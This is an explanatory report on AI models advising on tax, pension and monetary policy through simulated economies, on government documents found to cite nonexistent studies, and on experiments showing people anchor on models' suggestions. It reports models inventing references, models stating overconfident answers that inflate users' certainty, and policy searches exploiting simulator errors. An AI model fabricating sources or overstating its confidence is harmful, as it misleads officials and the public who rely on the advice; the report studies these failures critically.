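A simulated economy is a computer model of households, firms and government in which researchers can try a policy and see its modelled consequences. This is attractive for pensions because no country can run a reform for forty years and then go back and try another. In a simulation, a language model can propose a contribution rate of 30%, get back the number of simulated workers who leave registered jobs, and then propose something else. Developers can also train the language model by rewarding proposals that turn out well in the simulation. Both methods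 provide feedback on the simulated consequences of the advice, not just on how it reads.

### Setting taxes for a hundred simulated workers

Researchers were testing policies in simulated economies before today's chatbots existed. *The AI Economist* (2021) used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach a simulated government to set taxes and simulated workers to respond. In a one-period economy, the government arrived at the tax schedule that is optimal in economic theory. In a more complex economy, the workers learned to game the tax system, a response that the standard theory leaves out.

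Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, gave both jobs to a language model, a small version of Llama 3.1. Each of 100 simulated workers had an earning power drawn to match American incomes and a short biography. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and feels that higher taxes punish success. The simulation repeated three steps:

1. Each worker chooses between 0 and 100 hours of work a week, sees the resulting income and tax, and adjusts. The government shares all the tax revenue equally among the workers.
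2. After 128 rounds, which count as one tax year, a planner sees the incomes, the workers' wellbeing and the best tax schedules so far.
3. The planner raises or lowers each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points, and a new tax year begins.

The planner tried to maximise this score:

social welfare = sum over all workers of (utility ÷ income before tax)

A worker's utility rises with after-tax income and falls with hours worked. It also falls if the worker considers the taxes unfair or wasteful. Dividing each worker's utility by income gives someone earning $20,000 five times the weight of someone earning $100,000.

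The planner's final schedule produced 93% more social welfare than the 2024 US federal tax rates. This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because Congress did not design those rates to maximise this score. Real taxes also pay for courts, roads and armies, while the simulated government returns all revenue in equal shares. When Karten and colleagues made small changes to the planner's schedule and kept the best version, the gain rose to 114%. An ordinary search that started from the language model's solution therefore improved on it.

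The study did not compare the planner with a model that answers the question directly, so it can't show how much the simulation improved the advice. The planner's scores are indirect evidence that it used the feedback. It reached 84.9% of the best known score with its full instructions and 63.0% without the instruction to settle on whatever had worked so far.

### Six simulators of the kind central banks use

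Central banks often use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which are systems of equations in which households and firms plan ahead, markets adjust to one another, and random shocks such as a jump in costs disturb the economy. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) connected a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, to six DSGE simulators.

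At each turn, the language model receives the state of the economy and a signal of how economic news has changed. It picks a policy lever, such as interest rates, and a size for the change. The simulator then moves the economy forward one period and calculates a loss:

loss = sum over targets and future periods of weight × (outcome − target)²

If inflation is 2 points above target, unemployment is 1 point above target, and both have a weight of 1, the loss for that period is 2² + 1² = 5. Training rewards the model for reducing the loss and slightly penalizes large interventions. Each exercise has four decisions and a forecast eight periods ahead.

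Dubey and colleagues plan to compare the trained model with its untrained version, with random actions, with a simple rule and with doing nothing. Their October 2026 paper leaves those results blank, so it reports no gain over a model answering directly. It does report what happened when the researchers chose the actions by hand:

| Situation and action | Size of action | Loss without it | Loss with it |
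|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, rate cut | 0.05 | 216 | 219 |
| Recession, rate cut | 0.50 | 216 | 248 |
| Stagflation, rate rise, extra weight on inflation | 0.05 | 334 | 333 |
| Stagflation, rate rise, standard weights | 0.50 | 369 | 378 |
| Jump in costs, rate rise | 0.25 | 2,664 | 2,996 |

Cutting interest rates in a recession, the textbook response, made the score worse. Dubey and colleagues point out that a policy's benefits may arrive after the short period the score covered. A model trained on such a score could learn that doing nothing is safest. In stagflation, which combines high inflation with a weak economy, raising rates helped slightly in one test and hurt in the other. The tests differed in both the size of the rise and the weight given to inflation, and someone has to choose that weight before training starts.

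### Trying policies before choosing one

Of these projects, only *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison with direct answers. Its simulator combines standard equations for firms, banks and government with neural networks that imitate how American households changed their spending and working hours between 2014 and 2018. The team adjusted the equations until the simulated economy resembled the American one. The simulator's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital in 2024 were within 0.8% of the real figures, but it did not predict the slump of 2020.

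Mi and colleagues then had a DeepSeek model set either taxes or pension rules, with the aim of raising GDP. In one version, the model decided directly. In the other, it proposed several policies, ran them through the simulator and picked one. They ran each version five times, with and without an epidemic in 2020. These are the average gains from using the simulator:

| | Score over the whole period | GDP in 2025 | Hours worked in 2025 |
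|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, no epidemic | +6.1% | +8.9% | +13.3% |
| Taxes, epidemic | +6.6% | +10.3% | +15.3% |
| Pensions, no epidemic | +1.2% | +2.1% | +3.1% |
| Pensions, epidemic | +1.7% | +2.7% | +4.1% |

With the simulator, the model generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and the simulated households responded by working longer. On pensions, it chose later retirement and, in most years, lower contributions.

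A gain of nearly 9% of GDP from better tax policy would be enormous, but its size depends partly on how bad the direct answers were. When answering directly, the model had to guess how an unfamiliar simulated economy would react. An economist with the same simulator, or a simple program that tried thousands of tax rates, might have matched or outperformed the language model.

The advice also reversed when Mi and colleagues changed the goal. When asked to maximize social welfare instead of GDP, the model with the simulator chose higher and more progressive income taxes. Compared with direct answers, welfare in the final year was 34.4% higher and GDP 11.1% lower. When asked for a larger pension fund, its average contribution rate was 17.5%, compared with 9.4% for direct answers. The fund ended up 87.1% larger and GDP 2.5% smaller.

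A minister who asks for "the best tax policy" could therefore get either a tax cut or a tax rise from the same model and simulator, depending on the goal someone entered. GDP is a convenient goal because it is a single familiar number, but it does not measure how equally income is distributed or how much time people spend with their grandchildren.

### A fact and a value in one formula

In a simulator with dozens of equations, it is hard to see how much each assumption matters. A formula for the best tax rate on the highest earners is small enough to work by hand, and Karten and colleagues used a related one as a benchmark. Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, derive it by considering a small rise, d, in the top tax rate, t. For each top earner, the rise has three effects:

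extra revenue = d × (average top income − threshold)

loss to the earner = g × extra revenue

revenue lost because reported income falls = d × e × average top income × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here g is the value society places on an extra dollar for a top earner, compared with a dollar of government revenue. The response e is the percentage by which reported income rises when earners keep 1% more of each extra dollar. The threshold is the income at which the top rate starts.

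If the extra revenue is worth more than the two losses combined, the government should raise the rate further. At the best rate, they are equal. Dividing everything by the extra revenue gives:

1 − g = a × e × t ÷ (1 − t)

t = (1 − g) ÷ (1 − g + a × e)

The number a describes the shape of the top of the income distribution. It equals average top income divided by the gap between that average and the threshold. In the United States, the richest 1% had incomes above about $400,000 and averaged about $1.2 million, so a was 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5. The best top rate then depends on g and e:

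| Value of a top earner's extra dollar (g) | Response of reported income (e) | Best top tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 73% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |

Starting from 73%, doubling e lowers the rate by 16 points, and so does raising g from 0 to 0.5. A reader who sees only "57%" cannot tell whether it came from a different factual estimate of e or a different value judgment about g.

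Diamond and Saez prefer the top row. They regard 0.25 as a middling estimate of e and think g is close to zero, because an extra dollar matters so little to someone earning a million dollars a year. The top American rate at the time was 42.5%, counting all taxes. That rate would be right under their formula only if e were as high as 0.9 or if g were 0.72. Someone who believes people have a right to what they earn could defend a high g, and no experiment could disprove that belief.

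Experiments could tell us more about e, which measures how strongly top earners' reported income responds to tax rates, but they couldn't settle it completely. Diamond and Saez cite a study that estimated e at 0.57 for taxable income and 0.17 for income before deductions. If g, the value placed on an extra dollar for top earners, is zero, the top tax rate would be 54% with the first estimate and 80% with the second. Part of the response is tax avoidance, which a government can reduce by closing loopholes, so e changes with policy, much like the parameters in Lucas's critique.

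The results also depend on which responses the model includes. *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, 2011) separates three ways top earners may respond to a higher top tax rate: working less, avoiding tax, or bargaining less hard for pay. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Determining the optimal U.S. tax rate for high earners* (2015), the best rate is 83% when the calculation includes all three and 57% when it uses a single response. If a simulator leaves out bargaining over pay, a language model won't discover that bargaining matters, however many tax schedules it tests there.

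### Why a simulated gain may not be real

Searching for the best policy makes a simulator's errors more harmful. Suppose a model tests 20 tax plans, none of which would change real GDP, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2%. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to raise GDP by about 3.7%. Testing more plans makes this false gain larger. Mi and colleagues used the same simulator to choose the policies and to score them, so some of their gains may come from this effect. A fairer test would score the chosen policy in a simulator that the language model had never used.

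A search can also exploit whatever the simulation predicts poorly. The tax gains in Mi and colleagues' study came from simulated households working longer hours, but the simulation predicts changes in hours poorly. Its error for individual changes was 0.94, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average change for everyone. The households also learned from behaviour between 2014 and 2018, and learned nothing more while the language model tried out taxes they had never faced. *The AI Economist* had a similar problem. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), cautions that policies learned in a simulation may fail in the real world if they are sensitive to the simulation's errors.

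Different simulators can predict opposite effects from the same policy. Mi and colleagues compared theirs with an established model by the economist Mark Gertler, using a scenario in which the government borrows heavily in the early years. Consumption rose in both, but output rose by 0.1% in the new simulator and fell by 0.5% in Gertler's. A language model trying to raise GDP would therefore have reason to borrow only in the new simulator. Diamond and Saez argue that a theoretical result should influence policy only if it survives reasonable changes in the model's assumptions, and the effect on output here does not.

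Mi and colleagues say they cannot tell which model is right, because nobody observed the economy under that borrowing plan. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) treats this as a general obstacle. Researchers can check a forecast of next year's GDP, but not what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted.

Using language models to play the people in a simulation introduces further errors. In *LLM Economist*, the model generated an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 who accepted the tax burden because it left at least 65 cents of the next dollar earned and took less than 25% of total income. The model made up thresholds like these, which affect how the simulated workers respond to tax.

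Newer models also misjudge how people respond to changes in income. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models predict answers from six American household surveys. On questions about responses to policies and economic shocks, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had errors 13.6% smaller than a forecast of no response. But when asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or give away, the median household said 5%, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. A simulation built on those models would probably exaggerate how much a tax cut boosts spending. The exaggeration may be smaller than these figures suggest, because total spending depends on the average household response, which a few big spenders can pull well above the median.

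On other questions, the models predicted too little change. About half of the unemployed people in one task were still unemployed a month later, but the three leading models predicted this for 94% to 100% of them. An analyst therefore can't correct the simulated people's responses by scaling them all down.

Simulated people may also be more attentive than real people. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compared models with real people in a field experiment on job choices and found that the models did not reproduce human inattention. If a pension formula changes, for example, simulated workers may all respond immediately, even though many real workers never read the letter announcing the change.

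### Exploring instead of predicting

Defenders of simulation reply that prediction was never its main purpose. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, draws on Steve Bankes's distinction between two uses of models. Researchers can build a single model to stand in for the real system, or they can accept that many models are plausible and run all of them to find out which assumptions change the conclusion. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a classic example of how a simulation can be informative without predicting anything. Simulated residents with only a mild preference for similar neighbours still sorted themselves into separate districts, which showed that segregation can arise without strong prejudice.

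The pension example can be explored in the same way. With 60 pensioners for every 100 workers, a country needs a contribution rate of 30% to keep pensions at half of wages if nobody stops contributing. Suppose instead that each percentage point above the old rate of 20% drives a fixed share of workers out of registered jobs:

| Workers lost per extra point | Rate needed to keep pensions at half of wages |
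|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 0.5% | 31.9% |
| 1% | 35.5% |
| 1.5% | No rate is high enough |

At around 1.3%, the plan goes from expensive to impossible, because each further increase loses more revenue than it raises. The ministry can use the table to see which fact to investigate before raising the rate, though the table does not predict what workers will do. It would be just as useful if a language model had proposed the plan.

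Even a simulation that is plainly wrong can be useful. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes work with one institution on preparing for emergencies. When simulated people behaved unrealistically, the policymakers explained what would really happen, which revealed practical knowledge that nobody had written down. Hayek thought central planners lacked this kind of local knowledge. In the same study, policymakers who had checked the simulation on ordinary scenarios went on to trust it on new ones. That is risky because a simulation that reproduces familiar conditions can still be wrong about a new rule.

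The case for exploration is strongest when users can see the assumptions. Anyone can read Schelling's rule, change it and run the model again. Dubey and colleagues say their simulators make assumptions explicit but are "not an oracle", and they plan to report each simulator's results separately, along with the worst case. But when language models play the people, the assumptions are hidden in the models' training. Chen concedes that such simulations lose the clear link between assumption and outcome. Chen also argues that typing a question and getting a story back encourages policymakers to treat the simulation as a crystal ball, but accepts that exploration can produce false confidence too.

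Luo and colleagues worry more about politics. A dispute over who should pay can turn into a technical argument about a model that most legislators cannot examine, which gives power to whoever commissioned the model. Once a doubtful result enters the official record, later researchers may calibrate their own models against it. An accurate simulation can also do harm, because a government that can predict how immigrants respond to policy could use those predictions to make deportations more effective as well as to improve services.

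They propose that the people affected should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and that whoever commissions a simulation should not control the checks on it. In a pension simulation, a bricklayer might ask how many people are forced by their health to stop work before they can draw a pension. A simulator that reports only GDP and the fund's balance would leave that number out.

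## What happens when governments and analysts rely on AI policy advice?

Several governments have published policy documents that cite nonexistent studies, and in most of these cases someone has admitted using AI. The errors led to corrections, a partial refund and a withdrawn national policy, but nobody has shown that a model chose the policies. Experiments suggest that people who see a model's suggestions often work faster or more accurately, but also tend to adopt the suggested view of the problem and become too sure of their answers.

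### Documents with false references

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a health workforce plan written by the consulting firm Deloitte. The 526-page plan cost nearly $1.6 million and covered topics such as virtual care and how to keep nurses and doctors. According to CTV News, it was meant to guide ten years of hiring decisions.

That November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed that the plan cited research papers that don't exist, at least four of them according to the local station VOCM. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, adds that the plan used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Some of these papers named real researchers as authors. One of these researchers, the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy,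 had worked with only three of her six listed co-authors.

The health department told Deloitte to check every citation and report back. Deloitte said it would correct a small number of citations and that its findings and recommendations still stood. They could still stand if other evidence supports them, but if a cost estimate came from an invented study, deleting the study leaves the estimate unsupported. Readers can't tell which is the case without seeing the remaining evidence. Outside scrutiny was also limited. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that internal emails show that Deloitte helped write the government's response to the original investigation.

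Deloitte's Australian firm had made similar mistakes in a welfare report that cost about $290,000. A researcher noticed references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The firm had to refund part of the fee, though it too said the corrections did not affect its recommendations.

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April. Two weeks after publication, the news outlet News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. The journals were real, but editors at three of them confirmed that they had never published the articles, according to The Next Web. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reported that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft, saying that the failure had compromised its credibility.

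Nobody caught the draft's errors during internal review or Cabinet approval. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* describes a parliamentary hearing in May at which Malatsi accepted that both the department's systems and individuals had failed. The department suspended two officials while it investigated. It also appointed seven outside experts to check the evidence and challenge the policy positions in the next draft, which officials will still write. When committee members asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy on AI, Malatsi said it did not.

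The department first aimed to publish the new draft in January 2027. By October 2026, the date had slipped to March 2027 at the earliest (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). The references, which somebody could have checked in an afternoon, have therefore helped to delay the policy by at least 11 months.

In the United States, false references became part of a lawsuit. In June 2026 the federal health department invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress had reserved most of the money for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation had proved effective. The department now required every applicant to teach abstinence and "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later it cancelled nearly all existing grants. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued.

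In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that some of the studies cited in support of body literacy appeared not to exist or not to support the claims attached to them, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to a declaration filed with the plaintiffs' case, five of the seven cited articles did not exist as cited. Two looked invented, and three resembled articles in other journals. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) attributes the count to Cooper, who was quoting the declaration.

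Cooper concluded that the new policy was probably unlawful. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred the department from carrying it out until a final ruling, but did not restore the cancelled grants. The policy had many problems besides the false citations, and Cooper might well have blocked it even if every reference had been genuine. The department had not defined several of its requirements or explained why every programme should teach abstinence, and it admitted in its notice that standards for body literacy hardly existed.

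### Proven and suspected uses of AI

Reports about these documents often treat AI use as a fact, but the people responsible have admitted to different things:

| Document | What somebody has admitted | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland health plan | Deloitte used AI to support a small number of citations | That AI shaped the analysis or recommendations (Deloitte denies that AI wrote the report) |
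| Australian welfare report | Deloitte used an OpenAI system to help create the report | That AI shaped the recommendations |
| South African AI policy | Two suspended officials said that drafters had used ChatGPT for editing | That ChatGPT invented the references |
| US grant notices | Nothing in the court's opinion | That anyone used AI |

Malatsi called AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation" for the fake sources in South Africa's AI policy, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). The department's director-general later told the hearing that the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish. When the committee's chair pressed her, she would not confirm this because the investigation was continuing. If the account is right, someone else may have made the original error, and South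 African officials copied it without checking.

The Newfoundland plan and the South African policy are the closest of these cases to the advice a minister might seek on pensions, because both concern the design of a whole system. But they are evidence about careless drafting, and neither shows what a model would have recommended for the health workforce or whether its recommendation would have been worse than Deloitte's.

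### A simple question and a simple tariff

A different suspicion arose in April 2025, when the US government announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of its trading partners. Journalists and social media users reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all suggested much the same method when users asked for an easy way to set tariffs that would even out trade deficits. The Office of the US Trade Representative had published this formula:

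tariff = (imports − exports) ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

ε is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%, and φ is the share of the tariff that is passed on to import prices. The Office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so the formula reduces to the trade deficit divided by imports. The government then roughly halved the result and applied a minimum of 10%.

Suppose the United States buys $100 billion of goods a year from a country and sells it $40 billion. The formula gives 60%, which the government would halve to 30%. If import prices rose by the full amount of the tariff, φ would be 1 and the formula would give only 15% before halving. This one factual assumption changes the answer fourfold, but a reader who sees only "deficit divided by imports" would not know it exists. The formula also holds exports constant, so it leaves out retaliation. It also assumes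 that trade with each country should balance, which is a contestable goal. A country that buys coffee from one partner and sells aircraft to another can run a deficit with the first even if neither side has acted unfairly.

The match is only weak evidence that officials used a chatbot. Anyone who wants a simple way to set a tariff that closes a deficit is likely to divide one number by the other, whether or not they consult a model. The people testing the chatbots had also seen the tariffs before they wrote their prompts, so they knew what answer to look for.

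The models' answers in this episode largely reflect the wording of the prompts. A user who asks for an easy way to eliminate deficits has already chosen the goal and ruled out complicated answers. A model that supplies a formula has followed the instructions, but the formula may be poor policy. Similarly, if a minister asked for an easy way to balance the pension fund, a model could suggest a 30% contribution rate without mentioning the workers who might drop out or asking who should bear the cost. These tests were informal, however, and do not show how often models would offer the same formula in response to an open question about trade policy.

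### Why false references are easier to catch than poor judgement

Anyone with a library catalogue can check whether a reference exists, and checking a sample is often enough to reveal a problem. At least six of the 67 references in the South African draft were false, so checking ten at random would have given about a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 20 would have given an 89% chance. Disputes over invented articles also end quickly, because nobody can defend one once the journal's editor has said that it never appeared.

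Citing a real study that does not support the claim is an error that is harder to catch than citing an invented one, because the checker has to read the study and understand its methods. RAND's test of policy claims suggests that AI systems are unreliable at judging how strongly a report supports a claim, so having a second model check the citations is only a partial safeguard.

Poor judgement is even harder to detect, for the same reasons that a pension reform is hard to test. A version of the Newfoundland plan with only genuine citations might have recommended bonuses for nurses who stay five years. If too few nurses stayed, the plan's defenders could blame the economy or a later government that cut the bonus.

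The American lawsuit shows that outsiders can challenge a policy's reasoning as well as its references, but challenging the reasoning takes far more work. The plaintiffs had a reason to sue because they had lost money. They supplied statements from people who ran the programmes, and Cooper took 61 pages to explain the ruling. Even then, the court could examine only whether the department had considered the evidence and explained its decision. It could not replace the department's judgement with its own. Cooper wrote that the department was free to form its own views on how to reduce teenage pregnancy, or even on whether to try. A well-explained policy with accurate references could pass this test and still not reduce teenage pregnancy.

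The public record is distorted because journalists find the documents with invented articles, while documents with bad advice and good references attract no attention. Correcting the references can make matters worse if readers then assume that somebody has also checked the reasoning. Newer models that search the web may invent fewer references, which would be an improvement but would also remove the clearest sign that nobody had checked the work.

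Successful uses are also easy to miss, because they rarely make the news. In May 2025 the British government reported that Consult, its AI tool for sorting responses to public consultations, had produced nearly the same results as officials on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures with more than 2,000 responses. The government was evaluating its own tool, and officials could check the results against the responses. Sorting responses is much easier than deciding what to do about them, but it is still useful, because officials who can read every response are less likely to overlook a group such as bricklayers who cannot work until 67.

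### How suggestions change an expert's analysis

The topics an analyst picks for a set of documents affect which problems the analyst goes on to consider. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's suggestions influence that choice. They gave four policy experts transcripts of interviews with people who shape India's policy on AI. The experts saw suggestions from a version of GPT-4 on screen but could not question the model.

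In the first stage, each expert read a transcript and listed its topics. Two experts worked alone and listed 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into 27. The other two received a list of 22 topics from the model. They listed 14 and 12, mostly taken from the model's list, and combined them into 12. They spent most of their effort merging or deleting the model's topics.

All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. The model's list covered 15 of them in some form but missed civil society advocacy, transport, policy institutions, academia, and policing and surveillance. These topics took up little of the transcripts, but the research assistants who took notes reported that the experts firmly defended keeping policing and surveillance on the list. A topic can matter a great deal to the people affected by a policy even if interviewees rarely mention it.

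In the second stage, the experts assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of four new transcripts. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with the model's labels already in place. With the model's labels, their average speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute, and their agreement with the model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% on a measure that corrects for chance matches.

Those averages hide large differences between the experts:

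| Expert | Speed alone → with labels (words a minute) | Agreement with the model alone → with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 → 130 | 50.2% → 68.9% |
| 2 | 92 → 215 | 36.6% → 70.7% |
| 3 | 87 → 330 | 59.6% → 62.2% |
| 4 | Excluded because of interruptions | 29.0% → 84.4% |

A large gain in speed does not always bring a large shift towards the model's view. Expert 3 worked nearly four times as fast but agreed with the model barely more than before, while Expert 4 shifted the most. These individual figures are rough because each expert labelled a different transcript in each condition, and some transcripts may have been easier than others.

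Choi and colleagues attribute the rise in agreement to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer seen. The experiment supports this, since agreement rose for all four experts, but it does not show that the labels got worse. Some suggestions may have reminded an expert of a topic they would have missed, and there was no independent set of correct labels to check against. The first stage was also very small, with two experts on each side and a different transcript for each. Still, if experts edit a model's list more readily than they extend it, the narrow range of reforms that models suggest could carry over into official analysis. A pensions analyst who starts from a model's short list might refine the options on it and never add tax finance.

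### More accurate and more overconfident

Researchers can more easily test whether a model's answer improves people's judgement when the questions have known answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning. The participants expected to be right 70% of the time and were right 66% of the time, so they were overconfident by only about 4 points.

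In a second experiment, participants answered a question, saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own answer and confidence. Some participants also saw how confident the model was. The model's help raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but confidence rose by more. These are the effects that Sun and colleagues report:

| | Saw the model's answer | Also saw its confidence |
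|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, all participants | +4.2 points | +7.6 points |
| Accuracy, participants who were unsure at first | +8.6 points | +11.9 points |
| Overconfidence, participants who were unsure at first | +7.0 points | +14.1 points |

Across all participants, showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy, but it significantly increased overconfidence. This is unsurprising, since all five models the team tested were overconfident, by about 20 points for the best and 60 for the worst. Participants who were already sure of their answer barely reacted to the model. The less certain participants, who most needed help, therefore benefited most, but the model also misled them most about how much they knew.

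The result for the model's less confident answers is the most relevant to policy. When a model gave its answer a probability of between 80% and 90%, seeing that answer made participants considerably more overconfident but no more accurate. On a contested reform, a model should often be less sure than that. If ministers reacted as these participants did, the model's answer would make them more confident without making them more accurate.

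Overconfidence does harm when people use their confidence to decide how much to commit, but not when they only need to pick the right answer. A minister who gives a new pension formula a 70% chance of working might try it in one region first or keep the old formula in reserve. At 85%, the same minister might apply it to the whole country at once. Sun and colleagues show in a simple economic model that such overcommitment can cancel out the benefit of better answers, but they did not measure how often this happens.

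Neither experiment tested policy redesign directly. Choi and colleagues came closer by studying policy experts working on policy material, but the experts labelled topics and made no recommendations. Participants in the other study worked alone on questions that had correct answers, and they had no responsibility for the outcome. Officials have colleagues and opponents who may spot a mistake, and they usually have more than a few minutes to decide. However, those colleagues and opponents would be less likely to spot a mistake if they had all consulted the same model.

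## How can such advice be made more reliable?

Officials can check a model's advice more carefully, and they can choose reforms that do less damage if the advice is wrong, which works even when nobody spots the error. Researchers have tested several of the checks, but mostly on exam questions and short-term forecasts, so their value for redesigning a pension system is partly a matter of judgement.

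### Rules for using models in government

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, propose five rules for policymakers, whose initials spell CRAFT:

| Principle | What it asks | In a pensions ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, choose the model and data deliberately, and stay able to do the work without it | Economists on the staff can still run the pension calculations themselves |
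| Rigour | Treat the output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources and expert judgement | An official reads the study behind each claimed effect |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributed to | One official signs the forecast of contributions |
| Fairness | Work out whom the model has left out or misrepresented, and look for them in other sources | The ministry interviews bricklayers |
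| Transparency | Disclose how the model was used, in more detail the more it affected the substance | A line is enough for help with grammar, but not for a pension formula |

One paper divides policymaking into collecting information, interpreting it, combining it and drafting the policy. It predicts that models will help with all four stages and calls them "perhaps the most capable" at drafting. The risks it lists include invented sources, bias against countries with little text in the training data, leaks of confidential material, and officials losing skills they no longer practise.

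The high rating for drafting fits the evidence that experts find models' recommendations clear and coherent. But a model can change the advice when it edits the wording. For example, in tidying a paragraph about the pension age, it may drop the condition "if employers keep hiring older workers".

Fourie and colleagues recommend these principles but did not test whether ministries that follow them make better policy. They followed their own principle of transparency by disclosing that a model had helped gather sources and had written the first draft of their summary table. Following the principle of rigour would have caught the invented references in the South African and Canadian documents. But a ministry could follow all five principles and still adopt a reform that fails, because a forecast based on genuine studies can be wrong.

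### Planning without a single forecast

Planners were working on this problem long before chatbots existed. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) describes a fictional case in which American military chiefs commission a combat simulation detailed enough to settle their purchasing decisions. The simulation grows to several million lines of code. The staff have time to run only a few cases, and a small change to one input sometimes reverses the result. They eventually abandon the simulation and start building a replacement.

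Bankes blames such failures on confusing exploration with prediction. Experiments can't validate most policy models, so treating the models' results as predictions creates what Bankes calls an "illusion of analytic certainty". Analysts can instead explore several models to build an argument for a policy rather than a numerical forecast. For example, if a pension scheme stays solvent under deliberately harsh assumptions, the ministry can defend it without knowing which assumptions are true.

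Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, turned this idea into a method called robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where experts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how a system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. Pension redesign involves all three, since people dispute how workers will respond, what future birth rates will be and what is fair.

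The method has four elements:

1. Analysts generate a large set of plausible futures, from hundreds to millions.
2. They look for a robust strategy, meaning one that does reasonably well compared with its alternatives across most of those futures and by the values of the different parties.
3. They favour strategies that adjust as new information arrives.
4. People propose a strategy, a computer searches for futures in which it fails, and people revise it.

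Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed strategy did well in every case. An adaptive strategy did better. It set environmental milestones for the next ten years and adjusted policy annually to reach them, with a "safety valve" that relaxed the effort if it became too expensive. They then asked colleagues to invent surprises and tested the strategy against those too. The demonstration used a simplified model, and RAND experts stood in for the people affected, so it shows how the method works but doesn't show that governments get better results by using it.

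A language model could suggest possible futures, propose reforms and write a program that compares the reforms across those futures. It would not have to predict which future will occur, the task for which the evidence gives the least reason to trust it.

### Two reforms in three futures

The pension example shows how this differs from picking the best reform for one forecast. On the central forecast of 60 pensioners for every 100 workers, the contribution rate has to rise from 20% to 30% to keep pensions at half of wages. It would need to be 25% with 50 pensioners and 35% with 70.

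The ministry is considering two reforms. The fixed reform keeps the rate at 30%. The adjustable reform changes the rate every year to match the number of pensioners. Suppose each percentage point the rate is too low or too high does harm worth 1% of wages, through sudden pension cuts or needless deductions from pay. The adjustable reform always sets the right rate, but it makes planning harder for households and firms, which also costs 1% of wages.

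Lempert and colleagues compare strategies by their regret:

regret = cost of a reform in one future − cost of the best available reform in that future

| % of wages | 50 pensioners | 60 pensioners (central forecast) | 70 pensioners | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of fixed reform | 5 | 0 | 5 | |
| Cost of adjustable reform | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Regret of fixed reform | 4 | 0 | 4 | **4** |
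| Regret of adjustable reform | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |

The fixed reform does better if the central forecast is right, but the adjustable one has the smaller worst-case regret. If the forecast has a probability p of being right, the average regret is 5 × (1 − p) for the fixed reform and 1 for the adjustable one. A ministry should therefore choose the fixed reform only if it thinks the forecast is more than 80% likely to be right.

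A model's overconfidence can lead the ministry to pick the wrong reform. If the model gives the central forecast a 90% chance, the fixed reform appears to cost 0.5% of wages, half as much as the adjustable one. If the real chance is 75%, the fixed reform costs 1.25%, more than the adjustable one.

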